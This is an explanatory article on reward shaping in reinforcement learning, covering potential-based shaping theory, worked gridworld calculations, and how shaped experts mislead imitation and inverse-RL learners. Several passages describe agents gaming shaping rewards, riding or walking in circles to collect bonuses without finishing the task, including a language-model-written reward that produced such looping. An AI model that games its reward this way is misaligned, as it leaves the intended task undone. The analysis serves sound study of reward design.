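# Reward shaping in the training of expert demonstrators, and what imitation learners recover from them

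## Experts, demonstrations and the three rewards involved

Reward shaping means giving a learning agent rewards during training in addition to the reward for completing its task. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers use it mostly when success is so rare at first that the agent would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from.

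Researchers often record the behaviour of agents trained with reward shaping and pass the recordings to another program, which either copies the behaviour or tries to infer the reward behind it. The recorded agent is called the expert, or demonstrator, and the recordings are its demonstrations. The second program is meant to recover the task reward alone, which is difficult because the expert also learned from the shaping rewards. Researchers often study such problems in gridworlds, simulated worlds of cells in which agents move and act one step at a time.

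### One agent on a grid

An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three board, and a gem lies in the top-right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the gem gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here is just the agent's cell. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting less. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The shortest route to the gem takes four moves, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9³, or 0.729.

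The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. If the agent plays perfectly after its first move, up and right both have a Q-value of 0.729 at the start, while bumping into the left wall wastes a move and has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.729, about 0.656. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Up and right tie, so this board has several optimal policies, all with the same return.

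Agents need not always take the best action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-by-three gridworld to introduce the softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ). The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. At β = 10, the agent is about twice as likely to go up as to bump into the left wall. As β grows, the probability of the worse action approaches zero.

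### Two agents and the game of Gems

With several agents, the next state depends on what all of them do. The standard model is the *Markov game*. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how joint actions change the state, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected return, but its best policy depends on the others' policies, so a policy is optimal only relative to theirs. The usual replacement for optimality is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

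Gems, a two-agent gridworld that Haynam and colleagues published in March 2025, is a compact example. Each agent has its own colour, and a gem of that colour gives it a reward of 1. Purple gems give six times as much, but only when both agents stand on purple gems at the same time. An episode lasts 45 moves. Haynam and colleagues trained the experts with shaping that encouraged them to approach purple gems.

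The rules allow more than one Nash equilibrium. If one agent never steps on purple, the other earns nothing by going there and does best to collect its own colour, so two agents that both ignore purple can be in equilibrium. Two agents that regularly meet on purple can also be in equilibrium, and they may earn far more.

### Why rewards at the end are hard to find

An agent that knows nothing about its task has to find the reward by chance before it can learn from it. Theorists illustrate this problem with the "combination lock", a chain of H states in which one action moves the agent forward, any other ends the attempt, and only the last step gives a reward. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, a learner that does not adapt how it explores has to guess all H correct actions in a single attempt. Near misses give it no reward to learn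 from. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out that in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that revises its Q-value estimates after each move, estimates that start at zero stay at zero on such a lock until the first complete success.

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) work through a gridworld version in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their agent has 13 moves, just enough to reach the goal with no detour, and earns a reward only there. It explores by the ε-greedy rule, following its current best guess but picking a random action with probability ε. It needs on the order of A^H samples, where A is the number of actions and H the number of moves. With four actions, that is 4¹³, or about 67 million.

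A second agent greatly increases the number of possible action sequences. Hill (2025) notes in *Generative World Models of Tasks* that N agents with |A| actions each have |A|^N joint actions at every step. Two agents with four moves each have 16. If both had to get 13 moves exactly right, there would be 16¹³ possible sequences, around 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

These are worst-case figures, and they overstate the problem on an open board where a wrong step only wastes time. In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) model an agent that has not yet seen any reward as a random walk. They show that the expected time the walk takes to visit every state bounds the difficulty of finding a distant reward. For a walk on n connected cells with m links between neighbours, a standard upper bound on this time is 2m(n − 1) steps. An open five-by-five board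 has 25 cells and 40 links, so the bound is 1,920 steps, which a modern computer can simulate almost instantly.

Coordination is hard to learn even on a small board. If two agents move at random on a five-by-five board with two fixed purple gems, each is on purple about 8% of the time, so both are there at once in about one move in 156. At that rate they find the joint reward easily enough by chance, but it is still hard to learn from. An agent that steps onto purple receives 6 with a probability of 8%, an average of 0.48, while a gem of its own colour gives 1 for certain. If we ignore the option of waiting for the partner, purple is the better choice only when the partner is there more than one time in six. Early in training the partner is there less often than that, so both agents learn to chase their own colours and then meet on purple even less often.

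Other benchmarks have the same requirement. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a multi-rover task in which a point of interest counts only if a set number of rovers observe it at the same time. Raising that number makes coordination harder. The team gets its reward only when the episode ends.

### What shaping adds, and what it risks

The obvious remedy is to reward intermediate steps. In a second version of their gridworld, Dann and colleagues place small rewards, called breadcrumbs, every B steps along the shortest path. Any suboptimal policy can then improve by changing at most B actions, so the exploration needed grows exponentially in B rather than in H. With a breadcrumb every three steps, the agent has 4³ = 64 action sequences to try between one reward and the next.

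In a third version, the breadcrumbs lead the ε-greedy agent away from the goal and into a corner, where it gets stuck. It would again need exponentially many episodes to discover the goal from there. The optimal policy is the same in all three versions, so the example from Dann and colleagues shows that badly placed rewards can ruin what an agent learns without changing the best behaviour.

Extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) trained teams of agents to control three marines in a small battle from the video game StarCraft. The task reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which was too sparse for the agents to learn a good policy. The researchers therefore added a reward for damage dealt, which is a flawed guide to winning because it does not reward staying alive. Teams trained on the sum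 of the two rewards won about half their games. Teams trained with either of two methods that kept the rewards separate, one of them the researchers' own, won close to 100%.

Shaping is a common way to deal with sparse rewards, but there are others. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports strong results for agents that receive a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else, and attributes them at least partly to how well the method explores. Hill is sceptical of shaping because, in robot football, a reward for getting closer to the goal does not teach the robots to pass. Even so, a designer who mainly needs a competent expert quickly has good reason to use shaping.

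### Copying the expert or inferring its reward

Once the expert is competent, a learner can use its demonstrations in two ways. The first, *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded state is an input, the expert's action is the correct answer, and the learner adjusts its policy until it gives the recorded actions high probability. The method is simple and uses no reward. Its best-known weakness is that small errors take the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes larger errors.

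*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from the expert's behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues compare it with behavioural cloning, using the example of driving across a city quickly. A cloned driver learns to turn right at a particular junction, while an IRL learner might pick up a preference for roads with higher speed limits, which it can apply to streets the expert never drove on. The main attraction of IRL is that a reward, unlike a list of actions, can carry over to new situations.

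Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For one agent in Gems, two natural features are the gems of its own colour that it collects and the moments when both agents stand on purple. Their true weights are 1 and 6. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted sums of each feature over an episode, averaged over many episodes. The policy's expected return is the weighted sum of its feature expectations. In the single-agent case, IRL searches for weights under which the expert does at least as well as every alternative policy.

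Too many weights pass this test for behaviour alone to determine the weights. Weights of 2 and 12 rank all policies exactly as 1 and 6 do, and weights of zero also pass because every policy then ties. Each IRL method therefore needs a further assumption about how a reward gives rise to behaviour, called its *behavioural model*.

A widely used one comes from *maximum-entropy IRL*. This method picks the most random distribution over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that matches the expert's feature expectations. When moves have predictable effects, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward). If one play of Gems earns 6 more than another, the model makes it e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. The learner then chooses the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

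The model likewise gives each single action a probability proportional to exp(Q). This is the softmax policy with β fixed at 1, except that Q now includes a bonus for keeping later choices random. The expert can make mistakes under this model, but worse mistakes are less likely. More consistent choices therefore imply stronger preferences. If an expert on the three-by-three board goes up 99 times for every time it bumps into the left wall, the inferred gap between the two Q-values is ln 99, about 4.6, when the real gap is 0.073. The scale of an inferred reward can thus be badly wrong even without shaping.

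### R, R + F and R-hat

Three rewards are involved, and they are easy to confuse. The *task reward*, R, defines success. In Gems it is 1 for an own-colour gem and 6 for a joint visit to a purple gem. The *shaping reward*, F, is what the designer adds to guide training, and here it encourages the expert to approach purple gems. The expert trains on the sum, R + F, which is called the *training reward*. The *recovered reward*, R-hat, is what an IRL method infers from the expert's recorded behaviour. Researchers usually judge R-hat against R, although the expert never trained on R alone.

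Demonstrations don't show which part of a behaviour comes from R and which from F. Suppose that two experts in Gems walk straight to purple and always arrive together. A reward of 6 for standing there jointly explains this, but a small reward for every step nearer to purple might explain it too. The two explanations may fit the recorded episodes about equally well, but they predict different behaviour if a wall separates one agent from all the purple gems. The other agent then has no reason under R to go near purple, but under an R-hat that rewards nearness it still goes there and waits for a partner who cannot come. A cloned policy might do the same, because it copies the walk without modelling its purpose.

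Whether training on R + F changes what a learner concludes about R depends on the form of F, how the expert was trained, and the learner itself. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent according to the change in a number attached to each state, does not change a single agent's optimal policies, while a bonus for an event that looks helpful can make a different policy optimal. Training matters because an expert may stop well short of the optimum, or settle into a different equilibrium from the one R alone would have led to. The learner matters because two IRL methods with different behavioural models can infer different rewards from the same recordings.

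## Potential-based shaping and why it preserves optimal behaviour

A designer who shapes an expert's training wants the help of F without ending up with an expert that is optimal for the wrong reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a family of shaping rewards with this property. The designer first picks a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one where the agent is closer to success. The shaping reward for a move from state s to the next state s' is then

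F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. This holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one, as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

### Adding up the shaping along a path

On the three-by-three board from the previous section, the gem is four moves from the start and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be minus the number of moves left, so that it is −4 at the start and 0 at the gem. The four moves of a shortest route earn shaping rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The first is 0.9 × (−3) − (−4). With discounting, they add up to 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 1.1 + 0.729 × 1 = 4.

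An agent that first bumps into the wall earns 0.4 for the bump. It then collects the same four rewards one move later, when they are worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so its total is again 4.

The totals agree because almost everything in the sum cancels. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_N, the discounted shaping is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last, which leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end, the sum is −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀) if the potentials are bounded.

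The agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. On the board that amount is 4, which raises the return of a shortest route from 0.729 to 4.729 and the return with one wasted move from 0.656 to 4.656.

Shaping rewards around a loop cancel in the same way. Suppose three cells A, B and C form a loop, with potentials 0, 3 and 6. Without discounting, the moves from A to B and from B to C earn 3 each and the move from C back to A earns −6, so a full lap earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum from A is 2.7 + 2.16 − 4.86 = 0. A lap that starts at B earns −0.813, which exactly offsets the benefit of postponing the −3 of shaping still to come. Parr (2024), in his lecture slides *Shaping*, uses the undiscounted case to give the intuition for the theorem, which is that shaping should never reward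 a cycle. If each forward move earned a bonus of 3 with no deduction for the move back, a lap would earn 6 and the agent might circle forever.

### Why every action's value shifts equally

The Q-value of an action in state s is an average over paths that all start in s. Shaping changes the return of each of these paths by −Φ(s), so it changes the average by −Φ(s) too:

Q-value under R + F = Q-value under R − Φ(s).

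The shift depends on the state but not on the action. Klassen (2016), whose slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* set out the 1999 paper, derives the same result from the Bellman equation. This equation defines the optimal Q-value of an action as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s', a')].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

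Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The two terms after R are F, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the training reward R + F. It is therefore the optimal Q-value under that reward.

At the start of the three-by-three board, going up now has a Q-value of 4.729 and bumping into the wall has a Q-value of 4.656. The gap is still 0.073, so a greedy agent makes the same choice as before. A softmax agent also behaves as before, because exp(β(Q − Φ)) equals exp(βQ) × exp(−βΦ), and the second factor is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when the agent normalises these values into probabilities.

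Klassen notes that shaping shifts the value of any fixed policy by −Φ(s), not only that of an optimal one. An expert whose expected return is 0.05 below the optimum under R + F is therefore also exactly 0.05 below the optimum under R.

Shaping can still influence which optimal policy the agent learns. Going up first and going right first are equally good on this board, but a potential that is higher in the top-left corner than in the bottom-right may lead the agent to learn to go up first. Its demonstrations would then differ from those of an unshaped expert that happened to go right.

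### The converse, and what it leaves open

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any F without the potential-based form, there are some dynamics and some task reward for which an optimal policy under R + F is not optimal under R. Such an F can still be harmless in a particular task. The paper's abstract includes the same qualification, that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

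The proof builds a small task in which the shaping does harm. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) give a version of it in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, which extends the theorem to several agents. An agent in state s₁ can go straight to the final state s₃ or take a detour through s₂. Let Δ be the extra shaping that the detour earns:

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃).

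Δ is zero for potential-based shaping with zero potential at s₃. If Δ is not zero, the proof uses a task reward of Δ/2 on the direct route and zero elsewhere.

Suppose F is a bonus of 1 for entering s₂, so Δ = 1. The direct route has a task reward of 0.5 and the detour has none, so an agent that maximises R goes straight to s₃. Under R + F, the direct route still earns 0.5 but the detour earns 1, so the agent takes the detour. The same bonus would not change the agent's behaviour if the direct route had a task reward of 2, or if s₂ lay on the only route to s₃.

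A designer's freedom in choosing F depends on what they know about the dynamics. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) points out that if the transition probabilities are known, one could choose an F whose expected value is the same for every state and action, which would leave the policy unchanged. The original converse also relies on an assumption about the possible transitions. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result under weaker assumptions in 2022.

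### Shaping as a first guess

A Q-learning agent starts with an estimate of each action's value, often zero. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates in each state s and then training without shaping.

A single update illustrates the proof. Q-learning moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The error is the target minus the old estimate. On the three-by-three board, a shaped agent whose initial estimates are all zero moves up from the start and receives F = 1.3, so its error is also 1.3.

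An unshaped agent that uses Φ as its initial estimates starts with −4 in the first cell and −3 in the next. It receives no reward for the same move, so its target is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 and its error is −2.7 − (−4) = 1.3. This is the same error as the shaped agent's, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount. Wiewiora shows by induction that this remains true after any number of updates if the agents have the same experiences.

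The two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Both agents will therefore choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, such as greedy, ε-greedy or softmax selection.

The potential is thus a first guess that experience gradually corrects. A bad guess does not change which policy is optimal, but correcting it can take a long time. Wiewiora warns that an agent may need exponential time to find the goal if its initial values are below the true ones. For small problems, he recommends setting the initial estimates directly instead of using shaping. This is harder with a neural network, which has no table of estimates to fill in, so shaping remains useful in that case.

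### Potentials that change during training

Some designers revise the potential while the agent learns, for instance because a program estimates Φ from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to this case in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Their shaping reward is

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' is the time at which it arrived in s'. The number that the agent gains on entering a state is then the same number that it gives up on leaving, even if the designer has changed Φ in between. The sum cancels as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀). If the software instead recalculates the old state's potential with the new function, the terms no longer cancel.

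The same rule applies to annealing, in which the designer gradually reduces the shaping weight to zero. If w is the current weight, the designer can treat wΦ as a changing potential. The guarantee then holds as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state uses the weight that applied when it entered.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 per step and gained 100 at the goal. In one version, every cell the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the cell's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Neither potential converged, but the agents learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes, although more slowly than without shaping. Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply to these cases, because no initial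 estimate can include later changes in the potential.

### Building a potential from distances and subgoals

The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, V*, which is the expected return from that state under perfect play. On the three-by-three board, V* is 0.729 at the start, then 0.81, 0.9 and 1 along a shortest route. With Φ = V*, the training reward for every move along that route is zero, while bumping into the wall at the start earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729, about −0.073. An agent could therefore find the best move by comparing immediate rewards. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate of V*.

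Distance is the usual starting point. Klassen describes one of the original experiments, in which the agent crosses a square grid from corner to corner and loses 1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 cells of progress, which suggests

Φ(s) = −(number of cells to the goal) / 0.8.

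On a five-by-five grid, the goal is eight cells from the start, so the potential at the start is −10. Ng and colleagues also tested a potential half as large. They report that potentials of this kind can cut learning time substantially.

Subgoals need a little more care. In another of the experiments, the agent had to pick up four flags in order and then reach the goal, which makes five subgoals. If t is the estimated number of steps needed for the whole task and n is the number of subgoals already completed, the potential is

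Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

The formula assumes that the five stages take about equally long and that the agent is on average halfway through the current one. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The state has to record which flags the agent has collected because the potential depends on n.

Straight-line distance can be misleading when obstacles block the direct path. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compares two distance potentials in gridworlds where the agent sees only a small area around itself. In one gridworld, a line of deadly lava with a single opening separates the agent from the goal. With a seven-by-seven view, the success rate averaged over training was 0.56 without shaping and 0.84 with a potential based on the shortest safe path. A potential based on straight-line distance gave 0.45, which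 did not differ reliably from no shaping. Both potentials satisfy the theorem, but only the shortest-path potential leads the agent through the opening.

Even a good potential can give individual rewards the wrong sign. If Φ is 20 in one cell and 21 in a better one, with γ = 0.9 the move to the better cell earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 21 − 20, or −1.1. Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyse this problem in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Small improvements can earn negative shaping when potentials are positive, and small steps backwards can earn positive shaping when potentials are negative, just as the bump into the wall earned 0.4 on the three-by-three board. These rewards do not change the optimal policy, but they can mislead an agent early in training.

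### When the discounts do not match

The terms cancel only if F uses the agent's own discount factor. Suppose that F uses another one, γ_F. Then

γ_F Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ_F − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is an extra reward for entering s', and nothing later in the path cancels it.

A common version of this mistake is to leave out the discount and use the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. Parr notes that people sometimes do this in practice. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), language models wrote the shaping rewards and were not required to include the discount correction. The paper states that these rewards carry no guarantee.

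The three-by-three board shows how much damage this can do. This time let Φ be 4 minus the number of moves left, so that it is 0 at the start and 3 in a cell next to the gem. At the gem it is 0, because the episode ends there. With the correct discount, an agent next to the gem loses 0.3 each time it bumps into the wall, for a total of −3 if it does so forever. Taking the gem is better, as it should be, because it earns a task reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −3, for a total of −2.

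Without the discount in F, bumping into the wall carries no penalty, while taking the gem still comes to −2. The best policy is then to walk up to the gem and never take it. Omitting the discount does no harm on this board if Φ is minus the number of moves left, because the extra term then penalises delay.

In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to move items between machines in a simulated factory on a five-by-five grid. They knowingly used a discount of 1 in the shaping, although the agents mostly learned with 0.95. With a positive potential, this mismatch adds a bonus of 5% of the new state's potential to the reward at every step.

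Ritz and colleagues judged the practical effect of mismatched discounts negligible on the basis of one scenario in which both discounts were 1. That scenario also had a different number of agents from the others and added an emergency signal that required the agents to freeze, so it does not isolate the effect of the discount. They also rewarded the agents only with potential differences, so their results give little information about whether mismatched shaping would preserve the optimum for a separate task reward R.

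### Where episodes end

If the potential is not zero in the last state, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return and acts as a bonus for ending there. Grześ gives an example with two final states, each one move away from a state with potential 0. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, so it is better under R. Under R + F, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

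The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends. The shaping reward for the last move then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it.

The rule also affects the simpler practice of adding a constant to every reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c is the same as using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. This does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can in a task with a final state, because that state would also have a non-zero potential. A positive constant, for example, gives the agent a reason to put off finishing.

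Time limits are easier to overlook, because they can end an episode in any state. An episode of Gems stops after 45 moves. Suppose a designer used closeness to a purple gem as the potential and did not set it to zero at the end. The agents would then receive a bonus for ending near a purple gem, worth about 64% of their final potential with γ = 0.99 and less than 1% with γ = 0.9.

Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero at time limits, as do Müller and Kudenko. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential there. Their episodes could last up to 324 moves with γ = 0.99, so this left a term of at most about 4% of the largest potential.

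If the episode's time limit is part of the task, the episode really ends there, and the potential of the last state should be zero. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learner can add its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and the last state should keep its potential like any other state.

### When training stops early

The theorem is about optimal policies, but an expert is whatever policy the agent has when training stops. Even a perfect potential does not ensure that the agent is close to the optimum by then. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 gridworld. When all Q-value estimates started at 1, or all at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable. Starting them at 0.01 solved that problem.

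With this potential, the best moves earn exactly zero and all others earn less. If the agent's estimates start at 1, every move it tries earns less than estimated, so it ends up trying them all. If they start at −1, even a poor move can earn more than the estimates for untried moves, and the agent may keep repeating it.

Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which has much the same effect as choosing better initial estimates. But moves into final states then receive a large positive or negative shaping reward.

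Setting the final potential to zero has a similar side effect when all the other potentials are negative. In the lava experiments, an agent halfway to the goal received a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, because this took it from a negative potential to zero. The best step towards the goal gave only about 0.12. Stepping into the lava is still never optimal, because the shaping adds up to the same total in every episode that ends in lava or at the goal, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that when the agent had a seven-by-seven view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

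In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) includes stored past experience and reward normalisation among the features of modern training software whose effect on the guarantees needs checking. Normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their size, and shaping changes that estimate. As a result, an equivalence like Wiewiora's held only approximately in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments.

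Correct shaping can produce a worse expert than no shaping at all. On an easier board with a wall in place of the lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave their agents a five-by-five view. All ten unshaped agents learned the task, but three of the ten trained with the shortest-path potential never did and instead went round in loops until time ran out. Without discounting, these three earned about 2.5 to 2.8 in an episode that timed out and about 2.1 in one that reached the goal. The researchers suspected that this difference caused the failures, so they shifted the potential to penalise standing still. Two of ten new agents still failed to learn. The cause remains unknown, and with ten runs per condition the failure rate is uncertain. Recordings of such an agent would show it circling, even though its training reward and the task reward have almost exactly the same optimal policies.

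## Bonuses for intermediate goals and how they change the expert

Most shaping rewards in practice are not potential-based. The designer rewards something that looks helpful, such as picking up a key, standing near the goal or moving towards it. Such a reward is called a *heuristic bonus*, or a penalty if negative. Potential-based shaping subtracts the potential of each state as the agent leaves it, but the agent keeps a heuristic bonus whatever it does next. An expert that perfectly maximises its training reward may therefore demonstrate the wrong behaviour for the task.

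### A detour for a gem

In an example leg of a game of Gems, the agent starts at (0,0), and a purple gem worth 6 is four cells to the right, at (4,0), where the partner is already waiting. A gem of the agent's own colour, worth 1, is one cell above the agent, at (0,1). The leg ends when the agent reaches the purple gem, and γ is 0.95. Haynam and colleagues do not give the formula for the shaping reward they used in Gems, so the formulas below are only examples a designer might choose.

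The direct route takes four moves and has a return of 0.95³ × 6 = 5.144. The detour collects the own-colour gem on the first move and then needs five more, for a return of 1 + 0.95⁵ × 6 = 5.643. Under R, the detour is better by 0.498.

Now suppose the designer subtracts c after every move for each cell still between the agent and the purple gem. On the direct route, the remaining distances are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the discounted penalties add up to (3 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.9025 × 1)c, or 5.803c. On the detour, the distances are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the penalties add up to 14.037c. The difference of 8.234c outweighs the detour's advantage once c exceeds about 0.061. At that point the penalties on the direct route total only about 0.35, but they are enough to make the agent skip a gem worth 1.

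Recordings of such an expert would mislead a learner that assumed the expert was optimal for R. If the purple gem is worth 6, ignoring the other gem makes sense only if that gem is worth less than about 0.50, half its true value.

A designer could instead reward progress by adding c for each cell the agent moves closer and subtracting c for each cell it moves away, which gives a bonus of Φ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ = −c × distance. This bonus also favours the direct route, but it changes the agent's choice only if c exceeds about 1.21. If the bonus includes the discount, as in γΦ(s') − Φ(s), both routes earn exactly 4c in shaping, so no value of c changes the choice.

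| Shaping reward | Return of direct route | Return of detour | Direct route is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.144 | 5.643 | never |
| Distance penalty | 5.144 − 5.803c | 5.643 − 14.037c | c > 0.061 |
| Undiscounted progress | 5.144 + 3.710c | 5.643 + 3.298c | c > 1.21 |
| Potential-based | 5.144 + 4c | 5.643 + 4c | never |

The threshold for undiscounted progress is 20 times the threshold for the distance penalty because omitting the discount here adds a term of −0.05c × distance, which is one twentieth of the distance penalty.

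The distance penalty rushes the agent past a gem it should collect, because every extra move adds to the penalty. A bonus for being close can instead keep the agent from completing the task, even if it differs from the penalty only by a constant. Suppose the designer adds 4c to the reward for every move, so that the penalty becomes a bonus of c × (4 − distance). In the cell next to the purple gem, the agent now earns 3c per move. If the row runs along the bottom wall, the agent can bump into that wall forever and collect 3c/0.05 = 60c. Stepping onto the gem earns 6 + 4c and ends the leg. Without a time limit, the agent does better by never finishing once c exceeds about 0.107.

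### Rewards for going round in circles

Progress rewards are much more dangerous if the designer forgets to penalize moving away. Suppose each move towards the purple gem earns b and each move away has no penalty. An agent next to the gem can finish the leg and earn 6 + b. It can also step back and forth forever, earning b on every second move, for a discounted total of 0.95b/(1 − 0.95²), or about 9.74b. Pacing earns more if b exceeds about 0.69.

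Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to the passage Klassen quotes from their paper, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not punished on the rest.

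In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues rebuilt the problem as a 20-by-20 gridworld. The agent starts in the top-left corner and the goal is in the bottom-right. A designer who roughly knows this might give a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. With their discount factor of 0.99, stepping right and left forever earns bonuses worth about 50, while a direct route to the goal earns just over 30, plus the reward at the goal. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, agents with this bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because they gradually discovered the loop.

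Harutyunyan and colleagues converted the same advice into a potential that changed during training, and their agents learned faster than agents without shaping. The conversion uses a second value function, which learns from the negative of the bonus. This method may still be unsafe, because once the second function has settled, the shaping reward equals, on average, the original bonus that made loops worthwhile. A fixed potential, such as the sum of the agent's two coordinates, avoids this problem.

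A repeatable bonus does less harm when the task is to keep going. In a second experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, and it received a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The plain bonus did less damage than in the gridworld, but Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that it still changed the optimum, because an agent that keeps the pole perfectly upright never earns the bonus.

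Reward functions written by language models can have the same flaw as the bicycle reward. In the gridworld DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, from May 2026, describes a reward function written by a language model that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

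With the discount of 0.99 used in those experiments, an agent that steps forward on every other move, collecting a bonus of 0.02 each time, receives a discounted total of about 1. This roughly equals the maximum reward for reaching the goal. Circling is also far easier to learn than the task, because the agent can collect the bonuses without finding the key.

### Paying once or every time

Many designers reward events rather than positions or movements. The effect of an event bonus depends heavily on whether the agent can collect it more than once.

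In the detour example, suppose the agent earns a bonus B each time it arrives in the cell next to the purple gem. It can then step away and come back forever, which is worth about 9.74B. If B exceeds about 0.62, this is more than the 6 it would get for finishing the leg.

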